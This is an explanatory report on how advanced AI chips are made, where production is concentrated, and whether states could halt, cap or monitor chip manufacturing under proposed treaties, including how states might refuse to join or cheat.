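# Could major states halt the production of advanced microprocessors, and how would black markets respond?

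## How advanced chips are made, and who controls each step

An advanced chip is a processor made with the newest manufacturing processes. The most important kind for this report is the AI chip, which is specialised for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres to train and run large models. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, and the factories depend on a few suppliers for machines that nobody else sells. Some writers on the dangers of AI conclude that a handful of governments could therefore stop production. Others expect states to stay out of any agreement to do so, to cheat on it, or to buy from smugglers. Much of this disagreement depends on facts about the industry, which are easiest to understand by following a single chip through production.

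This section uses the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, as its example. It was one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025 and cost around $30,000, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for stopping AI development.

### Design and the blank wafer

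Nvidia has no chip factory, or fab. Its engineers design circuits with specialised software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and send the files to a contract manufacturer, called a foundry. Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom work the same way. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), Intel is one of the few companies that still both design and make their chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to the notes to a draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, though some large cloud companies now order processors of their own design from the same foundries.

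The foundry uses the design files to prepare a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. It also needs wafers, which manufacturers make by melting very pure silicon, drawing it into a single crystal and slicing the crystal into discs 300 millimetres across. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest wafer makers, and Siltronic in Germany is a smaller one.

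### Printing the circuit

Lithography puts the pattern on the wafer. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and another projects the mask's pattern onto it. Developing the film then uncovers parts of the wafer and leaves the rest covered. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines. The most precise deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that, according to *Exploratory Visual Guide* (2026), an introduction to the industry.

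Light of 13.5 nanometres is hard to produce and handle. A laser from the German firm Trumpf strikes droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma that emits the light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, in a vacuum. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells such a machine, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Each machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. ASML took €4.1 billion for 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), an average of about €240 million each. The company shipped 44 in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026.

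ASML's monopoly depends on another, held by Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, which makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors, according to a post on longform.social about ASML's annual report. According to the report itself, *Strategic report*, ASML has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, so it is better understood as the final assembler in a very long supply chain than as the "single company" described in many policy papers.

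EUV is not strictly necessary until the circuits get very fine. With DUV light an engineer can print every second line in one pass and the lines between them in another, and by repeating the trick reach roughly the 7 nm generation of chips. The price is extra steps, each of which has to align with the last to within a few nanometres, and each of which can spoil the wafer. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes limited quantities of 7 nm chips in this way, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online primer. DUV machines are also easier to come by, since Nikon and Canon in Japan make them as well as ASML. (China's attempt to build its own machines comes later.)

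### Hundreds of steps, and what survives them

The next step after printing is etching, in which gases eat away the exposed material. Other machines add new films a few atoms thick, drive impurities into the silicon to change how it conducts, and polish the surface flat. The wafer then returns to lithography for the next layer. An advanced chip repeats this cycle dozens of times, which involves many hundreds of steps and takes around three months.

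The machines for these steps come mostly from the United States and Japan. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines for depositing and etching, KLA makes them for inspection, and Teradyne and Japan's Advantest make them for testing. None of these firms is as dominant as ASML, but a fab needs every type of machine, so a government that controls the supply of any indispensable type has some leverage over the fab.

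When the wafer is finished, testers touch each chip with fine probes to find out whether it works. The share that does is the yield, and it decides whether a process makes money. A simple textbook model shows why large chips suffer most. If defects fall at random on the wafer with density *D* per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* escapes them all with probability

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

With one defect for every ten square centimetres, a phone processor of 1 cm² has a yield of about 90%. The H100's processor, which covers about 8 cm², would have a yield of only 45% at the same defect density. Designers recover many of the damaged chips by including spare blocks and switching off the faulty ones. Still, a newcomer with all the right machines will at first make mostly scrap, and large AI chips are the hardest product to start with. Even Samsung, with decades of experience, is still working to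 raise the yield of its 2 nm process, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*.

The "2 nm" here names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. It no longer measures anything, though a smaller number from the same manufacturer still means denser and more efficient circuits. Most AI chips are made on versions of the 5 nm node of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the foundry that makes the H100. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It give an estimate of only two or three plants running that node. TSMC has since introduced 3 nm and 2 nm nodes. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 8% of its wafer revenue from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

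### Memory and packaging

A finished H100 processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because ordinary memory cannot deliver an AI model's numbers to it fast enough. HBM makers stack chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and run thousands of wires vertically through the silicon. Memory and processors need such different manufacturing processes that nobody can put both on one piece of silicon at this scale, so they are joined during packaging. The processor and several stacks of memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin base with dense wiring that passes data between them quickly, using little energy. TSMC does much of this packaging itself. After a last round of tests, the package goes onto a board and the board into a server. Nvidia's later NVL72 system packs 72 processors into one rack that gives off 120 kilowatts of heat.

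The contract chipmaking market shares below come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The HBM shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and the DRAM shares are Counterpoint figures reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Company | Home | Contract chipmaking, Q2 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
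|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% | – | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | 5.9% | 33% | 38% |
| SMIC | China | 5.4% | – | – |
| UMC | Taiwan | 3.9% | – | – |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 3.2% | – | – |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | – | 50% | 29% |
| Micron | United States | – | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT | China | – | – | 9% |

TSMC's 72.5% share understates its hold on AI chips, because the figure includes chips for cars and televisions. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts its 2024 share of advanced chips alone at 90%. The HBM market is just as concentrated, but companies' shares of it are less stable. A year before the figures in the table, Samsung had 15% and SK Hynix 64%. China has a growing maker of ordinary DRAM but does not appear in the HBM figures.

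### What a fab costs

TSMC spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and it has about 20 fabs under construction. The 2023 edition of Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at up to $20 billion, including the research behind the process. TSMC's figures for Arizona are similar. In 2024 the company priced three fabs there at more than $65 billion, or roughly $22 billion each, and expected about 6,000 permanent jobs, or roughly 2,000 per fab. Construction of the first fab began in 2021, and volume production began in late 2024.

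Besides money, a fab needs clean rooms whose air holds a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating theatre. *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen's essay on whether governments could slow computing by regulating fabs, gives figures for older Intel plants. One had 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. Intel expected another, begun in 2011, to take 10.5 million hours of construction work, or about 5,000 person-years. The essay also cites a fab that drew 55 to 65 megawatts, as much as about 500 of the Nvidia racks just described, excluding the racks' cooling. A fab today probably draws more, since EUV machines came into volume production only from 2018 and ASML's chief executive calls their energy use a long-term challenge.

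Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of chipmaking tools, and with them the fab, doubles about every four years. It contrasts with Moore's law, which grew out of Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the cost of making a transistor was falling exponentially. Branwen puts the cost of a new fab at $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries estimated that a fab would cost $10–12 billion at 7 nm and $14–18 billion at 5 nm.

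The law has not held up very well. If the cost of a fab had doubled every four years from 1998, it would have passed $100 billion by 2023. The Stanford figure of $20 billion implies a doubling time closer to seven years, though this is rough because the estimates do not all count the same things. Ross, whom Branwen quotes, noticed the shortfall as early as 2003, when fabs cost about $2 billion instead of the predicted $10 billion. Manufacturers had been getting more wafers out of each plant.

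The trend is clear, though, and it has reduced the number of manufacturers. About 20 companies manufactured at the 130 nm node and five at 22/20 nm. At 2 nm, three have products at or near the market. Intel and Samsung released their first devices early in 2026, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast TSMC's for the third quarter. A company can justify such a fab only if it sells enormous numbers of chips, which requires customers all over the world. Cheap labour helps little, since labour accounted for less than 10% of the cost of running the newer fabs of the early 2000s. These economics are the best reason to think the concentration is structural and will last, though they apply less to a government that is willing to lose money.

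### Halt, cap and monitored production

Different proposals to control chip production often go by the same name, and arguments against one are often used against another. A *halt* is an agreement to stop making advanced chips. A *cap* allows production up to an agreed number each year. *Monitored production* need not limit the number, but inspectors track the chips from the fab to the data centre and check how their owners use them.

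A halt, a cap and monitored production alone lead to very different stocks of computing power. After a halt, the stock can only shrink from its existing level. If each chip stays useful for *L* years, a cap of *c* chips a year means the stock eventually settles at *c* × *L*, so a million chips a year, each lasting five years, gives a stock of five million. With monitored production alone, the stock grows as fast as the industry can build chips.

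A halt, a cap and monitored production also require different kinds of inspection. Under a halt, any line making AI chips is a violation, so one photograph of it might be enough evidence. Under a cap, inspectors have to count working chips, which is harder because some chips on each wafer are defective. If a fab's wafers have room for 100 chips and 60 work, its managers can report 50 and divert the other ten, and the wafer count will still be correct. Monitored production also requires inspectors to track every chip for years after it leaves the factory.

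Despite its severe views on AI, *If Anyone Builds It* favors monitored chip production over a ban in its draft treaty, because new chips would have large benefits in permitted uses. The fallback, if monitoring and preventing smuggling prove infeasible, is a complete ban on new AI chips. Even a ban would require some inspection of fabs, according to the notes, to make sure that each has closed or makes only other kinds of chip. The notes are stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, because an AI chip works for only a few years, whereas a country that joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many more. The proposal does not mention a cap on output, which is odd, since a cap is the obvious compromise between monitored production and a ban.

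Branwen's essay also raises the option of ending research on better processes while existing fabs keep running. Chips would stop improving, but manufacturers could still make more of them. Branwen expects that prices would keep falling for a time as manufacturers removed inefficiencies, then level off.

### What counts as "advanced"

Each of these policies needs a definition of the chips it covers. The definition can be based on the process node, the performance of the finished chip, or the machines used to make it.

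A limit by node ("nothing below 14 nm", say) would be easy to write but hard to apply, because node names are marketing labels. Intel's "10 nm" had about the same transistor density as TSMC's "7 nm", so the treaty would have to specify a measured density. The limit would also affect many products besides AI chips. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, much of it from the same nodes. One package may also contain silicon from several generations. AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, uses its newest process for the computing parts and older ones for the parts that move data. A state with only older fabs could comply with the limit and still make AI chips, though it would need more of them and have a bigger electricity bill. Around 2012, the cost of a transistor stopped falling at the rate Moore's law predicted, so the state's disadvantage would be smaller than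 one would expect from the node numbers.

A limit based on performance comes closer to the policy's aim. According to the treaty notes, AI chips are recognisable today by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Phones don't need that much HBM. But designers aim for just under whatever limit is set. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia released the A800, a version of an earlier chip with slower links to other chips, which fell just under the threshold. A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A more serious gap is that a performance rule leaves the factory intact. A line that makes phone processors can make AI processors with a different set of masks, so a government that wanted to break out of the agreement would already have the plant, staff and experience. It is also unclear whether a fab restricted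 to phone chips could cover its costs, since high-performance computing, a category somewhat wider than AI, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the same quarter.

Machines are the easiest of the three to count, because EUV machines are few and enormous, and one company, ASML, knows where it delivered each of them. But a rule about EUV would miss the 7 nm chips that SMIC makes without it. It would also affect much more than processors. DRAM makers now use EUV too, and memory manufacturers of all kinds accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Even if a treaty froze the number of EUV machines, production could still rise by a third or more, because the machines keep improving. ASML's current standard model handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, and the next should reach 260. The company also sells upgrades for machines already in place.

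Existing practice combines definitions. The American controls of October 2022 cover both advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests monitoring HBM production, processor fabs, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines together. Combining them closes many of the gaps, but memory remains difficult. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) explains that the lines that make HBM also make standard DRAM for servers and PCs. Inspectors who wanted to stop HBM production without stopping standard DRAM would have to inspect a later step, where workers stack the chips.

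## The case that a few governments could stop production

### Outlawing faster chips

Anthony Berglas proposed a ban on faster processors in a paper on AI dated 2009 to 2012. "Just make it illegal to build the chips," he wrote, in a passage that *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes. He thought governments had little hope of controlling software, because once computers came close to human intelligence, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step. Trying to prevent them would be like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. But new processors, he argued, need large investments, very pure silicon, precise machinery and many kinds of expert, which nobody can put together "in someone's garage".

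Berglas pointed to the controls on nuclear fuel. A bomb is relatively easy to make once you have the plutonium, so governments guard the plutonium. He answered people who would miss the faster computers by arguing that we would refuse to have plutonium scattered throughout society even if someone invented a safe, affordable car that ran on it.

His moratorium applied only to *faster* computers, so factories could have gone on making the existing ones in any quantity.

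Berglas later gave up on the idea, according to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. The survey reports, from personal communication, that he no longer believes anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. It gives no reason, so it is hard to know whether he changed his mind about factories, governments or how much hardware AI needs.

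### Branwen's argument

Gwern Branwen argued the same point at much greater length in a 2012 essay, which he wrote before he came across Berglas's passage. He reasons that hardware affects which software people can create, that a few plants make nearly all the hardware, and that economies of scale will keep the number of plants small. He concludes that states can control the hardware by controlling the plants.

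The software Branwen had in mind was whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. He used estimates that it would need between 10^18 and 10^43 operations a second, speeds that supercomputers would reach in 2019 and 2111 respectively. Those dates imply that speed doubles about every 13 months. If hardware progress had slowed to half that pace in 2019, the later date would have moved to about 2200, so slower progress could greatly delay emulation. Branwen expected it to have less effect on AGI written from scratch, because better algorithms might greatly reduce the computing power such AGI needs. He also presented regulating hardware as a way to make that sort of AGI more likely to arrive before emulation.

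This premise now means something different, because developers train their largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Hardware therefore limits the kind of AI that Branwen thought it might not limit. But better algorithms continue to reduce the amount of hardware needed, which weakens the premise.

Branwen compares the centralised chip industry to a bow tie. Many skills, tools and materials go in at one side, products for every field of work come out at the other, and the fabs are the knot. In 2012 fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. TSMC's dominance today suggests that production has become more concentrated since then.

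Branwen argues that regulating the big fabs would achieve much of its aim even if chipmakers moved to smaller ones. Unit costs fall as a manufacturer's cumulative output grows, a pattern called the experience curve, which researchers have found in about 60 areas of technology. Many small fabs would each have less experience, so their chips would cost more and improve more slowly. If all the fabs disappeared, he writes, "the knowledge would be sterile", since engineers could make chips only by hand and in small quantities.

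He also quotes a 2003 paper on chips and American national security, in which Lieberman rejected the idea of a fab owned by the Department of Defense because it would be expensive and stay useful for only a generation or two of chips. If the United States cannot keep a fab at the leading edge by itself, smaller countries presumably can't either. But a government that would settle for older chips has a much easier task.

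The evidence that fabs are fragile comes mostly from accidents. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba flash memory plant dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant needed two days to return to full operation, and one analyst estimated that the world lost 7.5% of its flash production for the quarter. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a fab that Toshiba shared with Western Digital reduced the quarter's global flash output by about 16%.

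But some bottlenecks matter less than they seem. In 1993 an explosion destroyed a Japanese chemical plant that supplied at least 60% of the world's cresol resin, which chipmakers used in packaging. Memory prices soared, but the industry found plenty of alternatives within a week. A lasting halt would have to depend on things that have no substitute, and the best example is EUV machines.

Branwen thinks only states could exploit this fragility. Fabs are easy to guard against small groups, and if such a group damaged a few, companies would rebuild elsewhere within years, but governments can keep a fab closed. When Branwen was writing, every leading fab also seemed to be in the United States or an allied country.

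Branwen argues that nobody had seriously tried to stop Moore's law, so the fact that it had lasted about 60 years is weak evidence that nobody can. Governments had subsidised chip research for most of that time, and the main chipmaking countries had been at peace. Determined rulers have sometimes managed to abandon a technology, as when Ming China ended its great sea voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms.

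Branwen's argument concerns only feasibility. He conceded that a slowdown would hurt economic growth and the developing world, and that recommending one would require a very solid argument, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". He also didn't expect states to try it. He considered Chinese cooperation a remote possibility, because China's government depended on growth for its legitimacy and saw international agreements as tools of a hostile system. He was almost certain that no country would ever bomb a fab to delay AGI.

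His worry about China has become more pressing. When he wrote, the chief designer of the Chinese Loongson processor expected to catch up with Intel in about 20 years. China's SMIC already makes some 7 nm chips, so the United States and its allies can no longer stop all advanced production on their own.

### The 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted an agreement that includes China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. The agreement is closely related to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website.

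The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the text defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. Some models that existed in 2025 would have exceeded the limit, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

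Only the United States and China are essential members. They would form the first Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto any action by the inspectors' organisation, the Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

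A council of two is better suited to controlling AI development than chipmaking. Many of the companies that would have to close plants or admit inspectors are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which would have a vote at first. The council could add members, and Scher and colleagues expect the two great powers to get nearly every other country to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. For Taiwan, the researchers suggest copying a nuclear inspection arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

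**Article V** gives each country 120 days to find all existing clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, place them in declared facilities and register the chips, with serial numbers where available. Each country must then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Collecting the chips in known places would also make it easier to disable them, or to destroy them in the version on If Anyone Builds It, if a country broke the agreement.

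The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for training. If 16 of them run at half their maximum speed, the time to reach 10^22 operations is

10^22 / (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, roughly two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore do some training that ought to have approval, but would need great patience to do the kind that the agreement bans.

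Under Article VI, inspectors follow every new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. Any plant they cannot track has to stop making AI chips until the technical body approves its arrangements. Members may normally buy AI chips from one another, but the whole council must consent to any transfer of the machines for making them, even within one country. In effect, Washington or Beijing could veto a new AI chip factory in any member country. States outside the agreement could normally buy neither the chips nor the machines.

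The full text of Article VI includes a cap on output that is missing from the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*. The council may limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what owners need to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. The cap is meant to stop a country from building so much capacity that it could withdraw from the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. The draft combines monitored production with this optional cap and keeps a complete ban in reserve.

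**Article VII** covers how owners use their chips. On-site inspectors use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They can also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off, and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Slow cables between chips could also limit training, which requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Remote controls inside the chips might eventually replace many of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions need two to five more years of development.

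So the agreement mainly monitors production, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is less safe than dismantling the chips and the supply chain. A country that already has AI chips might break the agreement and build a superintelligence before anyone could respond. After dismantling, it might need a decade or more just to build the infrastructure. Scher and colleagues still keep the factories open because they believe inspectors can track the chips.

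### From monitoring to a complete halt

A few months earlier, three of the same researchers had described such a closure in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They compare several plans, including a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would pause the production of new AI computing power worldwide. They cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If dangerous AI needs hardware that nobody has built yet, stopping production soon might delay it by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. They add that a state might impose the moratorium unilaterally as a last resort.

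The plan is attractive because a halt is easier to verify than continued production under monitoring. Barnett and colleagues claim that "rival states can independently verify with ease" that production has stopped. They offer little evidence for "with ease" beyond the cost, size and fragility of fabs, but the claim fits their ratings of the technology needed for each task. They rate the technology for verifying a fab's shutdown "high" in readiness, meaning that no technological hurdles remain. They rate the technology for inspecting a working fab "medium", meaning that it still needs significant effort, and the technology for checking that new chips contain the right built-in controls "low". These ratings are preliminary estimates and cover only technology.

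Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) take a similar view of production in *How to Catch a GPU*, an analysis from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. Controlling new chips makes the search for hidden ones much easier, because inspectors then need to search only when a country joins.

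Like the MIRI draft, Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme tracks each chip from the fab, bars sales to outsiders by default and stops production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. If these measures fail, governments halt production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which would probably cause most of the resistance.

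Their comparison also shows that the factories have received little attention. Six of the eight proposals include tracking chip production, but only two include production caps or export controls on fab equipment.

They put the world's stock at 20.2 million leading AI chips. If each lasts five years, owners need about four million new ones a year just to keep the stock level. Even a strict cap on the stock, unlike a halt, would therefore keep the fabs busy.

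### How a halt would proceed

Barnett and colleagues list the tools for a halt in no particular order, but the way chips are made mostly determines the sequence. Governments would begin by declaring their fabs, along with the plants that stack high-bandwidth memory and package the finished chips. How many plants they declare depends on how "advanced" is defined. The definition might cover only the two or three plants behind most AI chips, or all of the dozens of highly advanced fabs that Barnett and colleagues mention.

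Declarations have good precedents, and Scher and colleagues collect many of them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers listed their capital ships and tonnage. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Fabs should be easier to declare than weapons plants, since companies advertise them to investors and customers.

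Next, governments would end the sale of chipmaking machines. There is precedent for such controls too. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc, including semiconductors, through a committee called CoCom, and American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment have covered dozens of countries. But these measures targeted rivals or tried to keep goods from reaching them. A halt would require the Dutch government to stop ASML from supplying its best customers in friendly countries, which is largely untested.

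An embargo on new machines would not stop the ones already in use. Suppliers would also have to end maintenance and withhold spare parts, wafers and chemicals. Barnett and colleagues include silicon wafers among the materials to restrict, and rate the readiness of controls on equipment and materials as "medium". Nobody has tried to end servicing for the whole industry at once. Owners could stockpile parts in advance or take them from idle machines, so it is hard to predict how long a fab that defied the halt would keep working.

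Even then, chip production would not stop immediately. A plant that starts wafers at a steady rate always has about three months' production in progress. The agreement would have to let the owners finish these wafers or require that they be scrapped in front of inspectors. The scrapping could follow Article V's rule for broken chips, which requires a certificate of destruction. The owners would also need time to shut down in an orderly way, because a sudden loss of power can disrupt a working line, as it did in the accident at Toshiba's plant.

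How much production would have to close depends on whether fabs could keep making phone and computer processors. TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm nodes supplied 69% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so closing those lines would remove most of the company's business. If the lines stayed open for other products, inspectors would still have to supervise working fabs that could switch to AI chips.

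Governments have legal means to restrict private industry under a treaty. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies, and amended the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues suggest Washington could gather AI chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. The same power might extend to fabs, though the compensation would be enormous. None of the treaties Scher and colleagues cite closed factories as valuable to the civilian economy as fabs are.

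Once the production lines were idle, inspectors could do much of the checking with satellites and electricity meters. A fab draws tens of megawatts, so a large fall in consumption at a known address would be easy to see. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that heavy electricity use can't by itself identify a secret data centre, because smelters, paper mills and fabs also use a lot of power. This is less of a problem for a declared fab, where inspectors already know which meter to read. However, meter readings can't show whether a fab is making AI chips or phone chips, and an idle fab that keeps its clean rooms running still draws some power.

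Governments can use their own satellites to monitor other countries without those countries' permission. Several Cold War treaties, including SALT I and START I, prohibited the parties from interfering with this kind of surveillance.

On-site inspectors would check whatever satellites and meters left uncertain. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor former missile factories for thirteen years. They stayed outside, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Checking vehicles from outside would work poorly at a fab still making other products, because a hundred H100 processors without their packaging would cover less than two sheets of A4 paper.

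Scher and colleagues write, somewhat inconsistently, that AI chips are easily told apart from others and that a chip's function is difficult to discern from the outside. Both can be true at different stages of production, because the large memory that identifies a finished AI chip isn't there when the bare processor leaves the fab.

A closed fab avoids most of this difficulty. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could put similar seals on lithography machines and occasionally check that they were intact. The cameras and seals are proven, although inspectors have never used them to keep an entire chip industry closed.

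The remaining choice is whether to keep the machines or dismantle them. Owners would want to keep the clean rooms running and the machines in working order so that production could resume if the agreement ended, but this would also suit a government planning to break it. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more assumes that countries have decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain. A fab with sealed but working machines could presumably restart much sooner, leaving other countries less time to respond.

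## The case that states would refuse to join, or would cheat

Even if fabs are as fragile as described above, a halt could still fail, because the governments able to stop production are among those with the most to lose from a halt. Any government that signed would have reasons to keep a secret production line running.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Berglas compared chips to plutonium, and Branwen takes the comparison much further in *Slowing Moore's Law*. He writes that after 1945 most people thought the bomb would inevitably spread from country to country and nuclear strikes would become a normal part of war. But by 2012 only eight countries had nuclear weapons, several others had given up their weapons or programmes, and nobody had used a bomb in war since Nagasaki. The newcomers' bombs were also crude by American and Russian standards. Branwen attributes this partly to tacit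 knowledge, the skills that engineers learn by practice and can't easily write down. Chipmaking also depends heavily on such skills.

One early critic of the essay granted that chips would be physically easier to control than bombs, but thought the politics would be much harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, with only a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five dominated the world militarily, and keeping nuclear weapons to themselves was in their immediate interest. Many of the countries best placed to build a bomb were in NATO, whose nuclear sharing gave them some of the benefits without the expense. But a halt to better chips would hurt every producer at once, as well as every country that wants to buy better computers.

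The critic thought cuts in carbon emissions were a closer parallel, and the record there is poor. On this view, the main producers would probably never agree to a halt, and even if they did, China would carry on alone. The critic considered this more likely than a world consensus that a few rogue states broke by building fabs in secret.

Branwen answers that an outsider would find it much harder to keep up in chipmaking than to get the bomb. If nuclear weapons followed a version of Moore's law, North Korea might have to double the power of its bombs every 18 months to keep up. Starting from 50 kilotons, ten doublings would take it past 50 megatons in 15 years, about the size of the Soviet Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever tested. After that it would need weapons more powerful than any the United States or Russia has built. Branwen also argued that a country making chips captures little of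 their value because chips are small and easy to trade, whereas a country keeps the bombs it builds.

The second point looks weak now that chipmaking has become so profitable. The first is a good reason to think that outsiders would struggle to improve on the best chips, but it doesn't address the critic's doubt that the insiders would agree to stop. It also matters less than it did in 2012, when Branwen's aim was to slow the improvement of chips. A state that kept making an existing design could still accumulate a great deal of computing power.

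The critic's objection is much stronger against a halt than against monitored production. The MIRI draft lets the two founders keep their chips and offers other members access to AI. In this it looks rather like the NPT, which promised countries without the bomb help with civil nuclear energy. Apart from safety, a halt offers its founders less.

Branwen himself takes a gloomier lesson from the same history. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had the bomb, and Americans expected the Soviet Union to need another five to ten years to build one. Some people proposed a first strike, others an ultimatum, and others a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons. The United States did none of these and accepted an arms race. If it wouldn't act when it had a monopoly and the danger was obvious to everyone, a government considering a secret fab has little reason to fear an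 attack.

### Would China join?

Branwen gave five reasons for doubting it. Two of them, Beijing's dependence on growth and its distrust of international agreements, came up in the previous section. Third, he expected corruption to play a part, since prestige projects and very large businesses attract it, and companies with that much capital can defend themselves against an unwelcome treaty. Fourth, Beijing tends to claim the right to do anything the West did during its development. It used this argument about carbon emissions and could use it again about chips. Fifth, he speculated that people in China might be more comfortable with robots, and so less worried about AI. This is the weakest of the five reasons, because the evidence for it comes from Japan.

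He expected many of these attitudes to soften before 2040. An ageing population might become less nationalistic, and China would gain more from international law as it came to benefit from an orderly status quo.

The fairness argument has become much stronger since 2012, because a halt would now freeze China far behind. In ChinaTalk's interview *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that in October 2026 the United States had computing power equal to upwards of 30 million H100 chips. He estimates that China had the equivalent of about one million in Chinese-designed chips and could rent nearly another million in Southeast Asia. Even counting the rented chips, the American lead is about fifteen to one, although Zakaria warns that everyone's numbers are hazy.

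China also has some reason to expect the gap to close. In 2024 and 2025 it imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine, each year. That was nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these machines. If China keeps importing at this rate, it could approach or even match American AI chip production within a decade, according to ChinaTalk.

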